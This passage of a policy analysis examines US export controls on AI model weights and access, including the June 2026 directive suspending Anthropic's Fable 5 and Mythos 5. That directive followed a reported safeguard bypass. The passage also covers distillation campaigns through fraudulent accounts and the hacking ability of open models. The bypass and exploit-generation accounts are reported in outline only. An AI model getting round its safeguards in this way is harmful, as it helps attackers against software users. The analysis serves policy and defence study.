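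The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10²⁶ operations as its threshold because it needed a measure that developers could apply themselves. For a given architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. Developers also set a computation budget before training starts, so they know whether a model will cross a threshold before anyone can know whether it will be able to design a toxin.

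BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weights of models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. A lower threshold would have restricted American companies without denying much to anyone. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better ones.

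Training compute becomes a weaker proxy for a model's capability over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scharre reported, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when BIS issued the rule would have taken about a sixth as many when BIS rescinded it. DeepSeek's V3, which was among China's best models, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or a twenty-fifth of the threshold, if its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed.

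A developer can also improve a model in ways the threshold does not count. Some models perform better when they compute for longer before answering, and this computation happens after training. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, and it is not clear that the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. The threshold can be too broad as well, because a very large model for generating films could need a licence even if it contained no knowledge of viruses or software.

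### The "LLM Mirage"

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that these flaws are more than technical. The "mirage" is the belief that danger to national security grows in proportion to the computation used to train large language models (LLMs). In their view, officials adopted training computation as a measure of danger because it is easy to count, and never decided what harm they were trying to prevent.

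Gupta and Reddie point to small military systems that would fall far below any threshold. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The Zhousidun dataset was created in China to train software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie add that the Chinese models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 reached the state of the art on chips that complied with export controls.

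The first two examples show that a computation threshold misses real weapons, but not that a better rule on weights would catch them. An army that can train a small image-recognition model on ordinary hardware has little need to import one, so requiring a licence for it would achieve almost nothing. The Chinese language models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their developers still needed large numbers of capable chips. Their success may be due more to where BIS set the limits on chips than to computation being unimportant.

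Gupta and Reddie's political argument is stronger. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. It did not have to show that the weapons risks had shrunk, because the rule had never defined those risks in testable terms. The debate became a negotiation over industrial advantage, and in December 2025 the administration approved H200 sales to China.

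One proposal would define "AI weaponization" by intent and capability. A system would qualify if someone intentionally used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or to make either substantially easier. It would also qualify if it could already do these things, whatever its developer intended. Using a model to study toxicology would not in itself be weaponization, but a model that could design new pathogens would qualify on capability alone. A crop-monitoring model that needed extensive retraining to find military targets would not qualify. Regularly updated tests would measure capability, covering data and algorithms as well as computation.

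This definition better describes what a control on weights should prevent, but a licensing office would find it harder to use. An exporter can read the number of operations from its training records. A model's score on a test of hacking ability depends on what tools the model has and how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to export has a reason not to try hard. The definition also excludes models that need more than a trivial change to become dangerous. For general-purpose models this line is hard to draw, because removing safeguards can take little work even when the underlying ability took months to train.

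Regulators could use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which weights need a licence. This approach would miss small specialised models, but it would not restrict a harmless film generator. The 4E091 entry already used benchmarks, but only general ones, and only to exclude weaker models. The June 2026 directive came closer to a capability-based control because officials were worried about hacking, but the Commerce Department published no test that other developers could apply to their own models.

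### Unlicensed transfers and theft

Even a perfect threshold would work only on people who might apply for a licence. If an American company sends controlled weights to its subsidiary in Dubai without a licence, BIS can fine the company or deny it future exports, so the company has good reason to comply. A hacker who copies the same weights has already broken the law against computer intrusion, and adding an export violation is unlikely to deter him.

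Employees can also steal AI technology. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. They charged him under trade-secrets law, which applies whether or not the stolen information is on an export-control list.

Licensing can still make theft harder by controlling where lawful copies go, because each additional site gives a thief another target and more staff to bribe. The 4E091 entry controlled the spread of copies through a presumption of denial and security requirements for storage in third countries. But the licence requirement did not apply to a developer that kept its weights only in Virginia, so it set no security standard for the site a thief would be most likely to target.

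### Securing the weights

The most detailed plan for protecting weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
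|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state hackers, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The security levels (SLs) distinguish between the actors that an export control is meant to stop. SL3 might keep a model's weights from a ransomware gang, but protecting them from a military intelligence agency that badly wanted that particular model would require SL5.

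Nevo and his colleagues recommend that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let fewer people access them. They also recommend that developers prepare for disloyal staff, hire outside experts to attempt realistic thefts, and use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running. For SL5, the highest security level, they recommend isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. They judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

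Model weights are large files, so limiting the outgoing data rate makes them slower to steal. Suppose a developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 million bits per second. This is enough to send text to about 6,000 users at once, assuming each receives 50 word fragments per second at four bytes per fragment. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than nine days even if the thief used the whole connection, which gives the developer much more time to notice.

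Most public evidence about how well laboratories meet these standards comes from the laboratories themselves. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including early limits on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop a sophisticated state that targeted the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends specific RAND levels, up to SL4, for models with certain dangerous abilities, but recommending a level does not show that the company has reached it.

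Edouard and Jeremie Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, were more pessimistic. They concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that leading American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. They relied largely on interviews, many of them anonymous, so readers cannot check much of the detail. Still, neither their account nor Anthropic's gives any reason to think a laboratory could have kept its weights from a determined major power in 2025.

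Domestic regulation can do more to secure model weights than an export licence can, because it applies to weights that never leave the country. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the machines that hold them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights, but lets each developer choose how strong that security is.

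## Controls on access to a running model

A developer can keep its weights in a well-guarded data centre and still sell the model's answers to anyone with an account. The GTG-1002 hackers used an American model this way, as have most known criminal users of AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict this kind of access for the first time. Its order applied to one company and lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

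### From the letter to the return of access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

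Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive told officials about this.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes this wording and reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's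 staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to reverse the decision. On 19 June President Trump said he did not consider Anthropic a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

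The first lawsuit came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its programmers included Canadians working in Canada who had been using Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and that Anthropic was not a party. Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

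On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5. A French engineer at Anthropic could therefore work without a licence on Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the model, but apparently not on Fable 5, the version built for the public.

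Lutnick ended the requirement for both models on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

It is less clear who regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had restored the model for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. A note added the next day said only that access to both models was restored. If foreign partners had to wait longer, they were waiting for the government's agreement after the legal requirement had ended.

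Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped its lawsuit by 7 July. That left the legal questions open.

### Two accounts of the danger

Most of the government's public case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort. Lutnick's letter instead cited, without explanation, the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models.

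Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said a demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model it tested on that flaw, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although the filter also stops more harmless requests.

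Anthropic gives a more detailed account and names the models it used for comparison. But the company was testing its own product, with hundreds of millions of users at stake, and it left the exploit code out of its first statement. The government published no technical evidence for its view that the bypass was serious. Anthropic also says testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department restricted a product whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

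A second dispute concerns reporting which suggested that the government acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) notes that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. If the report is true, it helps explain why the department restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. But such a group must already have got past Anthropic's checks on a small number of selected partners, and a nationality rule would not by itself expose someone hiding their nationality.

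### Three theories of what is exported

The directive was lawful only if something was exported. Lawyers have proposed that the export could be the model's weights, its answers, or access to the model itself. Which of these counts as the export determines whom a control covers. The table assumes the government requires a licence for every foreign person, as it did in June.

| Person | Licence if the weights are the export? | If the answers are? | If access is? |
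|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer in San Francisco who works with the weights | Yes | Only for answers containing controlled technology | Yes |
| Legion's programmer in Canada | No | Rarely, if ever | Yes |
| Hacker in Moscow who asks for attack code | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| US citizen in Ohio | No | No | No |

The citizen in Ohio needed no licence under any theory, but lost both models anyway.

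Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. Controlling them would therefore not affect ordinary users, but it would affect foreign employees, including researchers Anthropic might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

The letter referred to "models", not weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says this would be the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not refer to AI.

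The letter's wording can also be read narrowly. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving the public and withheld only the files, but few companies would risk criminal penalties by relying on that interpretation.

A missile programme could gain more from six months of a chatbot's engineering advice than from a copy of model weights it can't run. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some of this advice. The EAR and the State Department's rules on weapons both define controlled information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a machine wrote it.

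The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the weapons rules to test whether AI models would produce controlled information. It asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests do not show that the answers would help a weapons programme.

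Just Security argues that the exporter is the company that develops and runs the model, since it decides who gets access and which requests to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 opinion, in which the cloud company was not the exporter of its customer's results. But the two cases can reasonably be distinguished, because a customer who rents a bare machine brings the program and the knowledge, while a chatbot's developer supplies the knowledge in the answer. If courts accept that distinction, a developer could be liable for a civil violation even when a user tricked the model into giving the answer.

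Many of a model's answers would fall outside export controls because they repeat published information. But a model can combine scattered public facts into new instructions, and a private reply to one user is not a publication. An expert can need hours to decide whether a particular reply is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it. In Just Security's example, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A chatbot has to reply within seconds, often without reliable information about the user's nationality.

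This theory covers too little to support June's directive. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not mention individual answers or name any controlled item that they would help someone make. Mayer Brown notes that ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use the narrower word "required", defined as the part peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled features. A working exploit might meet that test, but a contract summary for one of Legion's lawyers would not. Rozenshtein therefore thinks that a ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, if the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

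Treating access itself as the controlled activity is the only theory that covers everyone the directive was apparently meant to cover, but it has the least support in existing law. In three opinions on cloud computing, BIS treated remote use of software as a type of service, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website after the letter. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that Congress thinks BIS needs more authority.

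For a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to show a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. A Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights, architecture or code.

The exclusion of object code from deemed exports strengthens this argument. Handing over a whole program as object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer might work backwards from it to the source code. It is therefore difficult to see why an answer from a program that stays on the developer's server would be a deemed export.

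That exclusion does not cover users abroad, because emailing object code to Toronto is an ordinary export. But Legion's programmers in Canada received none of the model's own software in any form. To apply the directive to them, the government would still have to identify what had left the country.

The best argument for the government's reading appeals to the purpose of export controls. Loveless sets out the case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A foreign intelligence service that can use a model all day has little need for a copy of its weights. This is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to access, but it does not establish that Congress has already done so.

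### The power over emerging technology

The letter also relied on a section of ECRA about emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The section allows the government to impose interim controls, including by informing a company that it needs a licence, which supports the decision to act by letter.

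However, the department must complete an interagency and public notice process to use this power. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked whether it had done so before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same abilities.

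Even a properly adopted interim control would not solve the main problem. It would let the government add a model to the technologies that need an export licence, but it would not change what counts as an export.

The letter's other legal basis, the control on military-intelligence users, has a similar weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The requirement covers even a Canadian who writes software for lawyers, who is very unlikely to have ties to an agency like the GRU.

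Section 744.6 might have been a better fit, because it covers services and the government would not have had to prove an export. BIS could have named suspicious accounts, or types of customer, and told Anthropic to stop serving them. Such an order would not have fixed the safeguards for everyone else, and it would have worked only for users whom officials or Anthropic could identify.

The Harvard Law Review essay also considers sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Anthropic might have made a similar claim under the EAR, which exclude published software. The claim seems weak, because Anthropic let people use Fable 5 without making the model itself available to them. Anthropic could hardly make this claim while also arguing that users never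 received the model.

### Distillation as a reason to control access

Distillation gives the government a way to link model access to technology transfer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running campaigns to copy Claude's abilities. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

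These figures come from a company that competes with all three laboratories, and outsiders cannot check how it identified the account holders. If the figures are right, the campaigns weaken an important advantage of hosted models, because a developer can close an account but cannot take back the answers or remove what another model has learned from them.

Distillation produces a new model with different weights, so the campaigns did not copy the whole model. If each exchange contained 1,000 word fragments, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. The answers can be disproportionately useful because they show a model how to work through difficult problems, but a laboratory still needs chips, other data and a capable model of its own before distillation is much use.

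The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. It argues that because the risk of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a deemed export, the risk of distillation should not make every reply a release. The comparison works well for an ordinary user but is weaker for a coordinated campaign, where the whole purpose is to copy the model's abilities and the laboratory doing the copying has already collected millions of answers.

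A campaign of bulk extraction could justify a control on that practice without treating all access to a model as a transfer. BIS might, for example, require a developer to get a licence before supplying answers to a company that it knows will use them to train a competing model, or put the laboratories responsible for the campaign on the Entity List. Congress would probably have to give BIS clearer authority for the licence requirement. Neither measure would noticeably affect Legion's programmers.

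Detecting the campaigns would remain difficult. The reported total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a developer has to find links between accounts, such as shared payments or similar prompts sent at the same times. The laboratories had already got around Anthropic's ban on use in China. A licence requirement would not make them more honest about who they were, but it could give developers a stronger reason to look for such campaigns.

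Distillation is also mainly a concern for those who want to slow a competitor. Someone planning one cyberattack needs useful answers that day and has no reason to spend months building another model. Distillation can lead to misuse later if a laboratory releases its copy without the original's safeguards.

### Export control as a domestic licence

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of frontier models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that he had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders objected. The final order set a 30-day review and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance. R Street describes the directive as the preclearance regime that the order had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary review.

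Formally, the government licensed exports and left domestic use alone, but the way the dispute ended looks much more like product licensing. The trigger was a fault in Fable 5's safeguards that an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign one. None of the reported conditions for lifting the control concerned nationality. According to Bove, when the models returned, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

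The exemption of 26 June is stronger evidence, because in practice its list determined which Americans could use Mythos 5. American companies and agencies had never needed a licence for their American staff, but Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, so they had to be on the list to use it.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without any publicly known export order. On the same day, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step. Although the request was voluntary, it must have put some pressure on OpenAI after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

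Anthropic's servers were an excellent chokepoint: the company cut off hundreds of millions of people within hours, which no chip control could do. R Street therefore goes too far when it also argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which a cloud service lacks. The government could stop all access quickly, but it had no quick way to stop only the access it was worried about, because Anthropic does not ask for nationality when someone registers, users can disguise their location, and an American can forward an answer to anyone.

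R Street's complaint about consistency is harder to answer. If GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, restricting only one of them achieved little. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its refusal to allow certain military uses, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the directive. This does not prove the department acted out of hostility, and Trump's remarks a week later suggest it did not. But without published criteria, the department could not show that it would have treated another company the same way. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, expected companies to respond by releasing new models more slowly.

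The best argument for the directive is that officials had to act before they could be certain. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive ability. The first approach avoids pointless restrictions, and Anthropic's defence relied on it. The second would cover nearly every frontier model, but it is easier to administer and may be wiser when a mistake is irreversible, because a government cannot take back an ability that has spread.

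The government's letter justified the control by referring to military intelligence, a concern that fits poorly with either approach. CEPA argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities that match or nearly match those of the United States. Their intelligence services would probably gain less from Fable 5 than a criminal with modest skills would. A short emergency pause while Anthropic tested the reported bypass would have been easier to defend than a licence requirement with no end date.

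Officials may have used export law because they had few other legal powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may be able to issue only one-off private orders. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Under such a law, officials could have ordered a fix for all users, explained their reasons, and reserved export controls for particular foreign customers.

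Until Congress passes such a law, BIS could at least apply the same test to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used it in 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite images. To list AI models, BIS would first have to define which abilities cause concern, and the listing would not settle whether remote use is an export.

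Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently, and they would have good reason to want a scale the companies had not written.

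## Open-weight models and models built abroad

The Chinese laboratories Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, so a foreign group can download one instead of renting, stealing or asking for a model. If one of these models is good enough for the group's purpose, premise 3 fails, because a licence requirement cannot withhold what the group needs. How much of the argument still holds depends on how far published models trail closed ones, and on whether governments can do anything about publication.

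### Published weights under US law

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. If a developer in San Francisco posts a model's weights, a weapons laboratory in Moscow can download them without anyone needing a licence, although section 744.6 would still stop an American from helping the laboratory use them.

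Many open-weight models come with licence conditions. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited military use. The exclusion depends on whether people may share the weights, so a ban on certain uses probably does not affect it, but a ban on sharing the weights with people in certain countries might.

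The AI Diffusion Rule left this exclusion in place. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* notes that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. A foreign developer such as Z.ai could therefore have ended controls on weaker American closed models by releasing a strong enough open model, however dangerous officials thought the closed models were.

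### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a delay. They take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. In May 2026 Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from a large table of results. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar method.

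Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The latest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists an October study of hacking ability.

| Study | Open model | Closed model or measure it matched | Gap |
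|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks; Opus 4.5 on networks | 4 to 7 months |
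| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI's figure for hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

The two governments also tested Kimi K3 together, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a gap in months. In one test, models had to build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models scored about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi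 K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

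### What the figures leave out

A gap in months does not show how much better the best closed model is. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. A model that matches last year's frontier would be little help to an attacker who needs that extra reliability.

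Estimates of the gap also depend on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which developers could not have tuned their models to. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That could explain much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight.

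For attackers, though, the gap may be smaller than these tests suggest. CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Ordinary users may face filters, refusals and closed accounts. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building an attack. A criminal might get more from a weaker open model than from a stronger one whose safeguards keep blocking the work.

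None of these studies reports a separate gap for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a closed model on 1 January that can turn software flaws into working attacks, and the government restricts foreign access that day. If open models trail by six months, someone will publish a comparable model around 1 July, so the control can keep the ability from foreign attackers for six months at most. The delay is shorter if officials take weeks to act or an attacker gets access with a false identity. The developer's own safeguards would also have stopped some attackers even without the control.

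Suppose a browser maker needs four months to find and fix the flaws in its software and update its users, while a maker of hospital pumps needs ten. The table shows how long each company's customers would be exposed to attackers who could use the new ability.

| Company | No control; repairs start in January | Control; repairs start in January | Control; repairs start in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 4 months | None | 4 months |
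| Pump maker | 10 months | 4 months | 10 months |

The delay helps both companies only if they start work immediately.

A delay is worth less when defences take years to build, because an attacker could wait until it ends. If the dangerous ability were designing a pathogen, six months might be enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

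Early access to an AI model can help defenders fix security bugs much faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026 after receiving Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But Anthropic provided that access voluntarily. An export control can delay attackers, but it does not give defenders the model, and a ban on all foreigners, like the one in June, also takes it away from foreign defenders.

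Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a fix before it reaches users and work out the bug it repairs. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies will have to deliver updates faster as open models improve, even if export controls work perfectly.

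### The chips needed to run a downloaded model

One copy of a model needs few chips, which weakens any reply from supporters of controls that weights are useless without chips. Kimi K3 is among the largest open models, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fit on three servers with eight H200s each, which would cost $72 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. A data centre within the November 2026 limit could run 31 copies of it.

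Smaller models need even less hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would fit on three H200s. Running it day and night would cost about $6,500 a month. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn concludes that almost anyone with some savings can do this.

Access to chips matters more when an attacker has less time. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If that price roughly reflects the cost of the chips, each attempt uses about 15 chip-hours, and 100,000 attempts would use 1.5 million. Running them all in a week would take about 9,000 chips, which a control on computing power might prevent, but spreading them over three months would take only about 700, which is within the November limit.

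Many people also use open models through a hosting company instead of running them on their own machines. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to smaller specialists, can host these models. A host can refuse requests and close accounts, much as a closed model's developer can. But a careful attacker can avoid hosts by downloading the weights and running them on rented servers, as CAISI did for its tests.

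Controls on computing power can do more before a model exists than after. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Training is one possible chokepoint. If Moonshot trains its next model more slowly because it cannot rent enough chips, everyone who would have downloaded that model has to wait, including criminals. Slowing China's industry and preventing misuse often call for different rules, but here the same controls can serve both aims because Chinese companies release so many of their models openly.

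### Encryption code, gun files and free speech

The US government could instead try to stop American developers from publishing dangerous weights. BIS could amend section 734.7 to keep controlling certain weights even after publication, but courts might treat this as a restriction on speech. The closest precedents are disputes over encryption software, which the government once controlled as a weapon.

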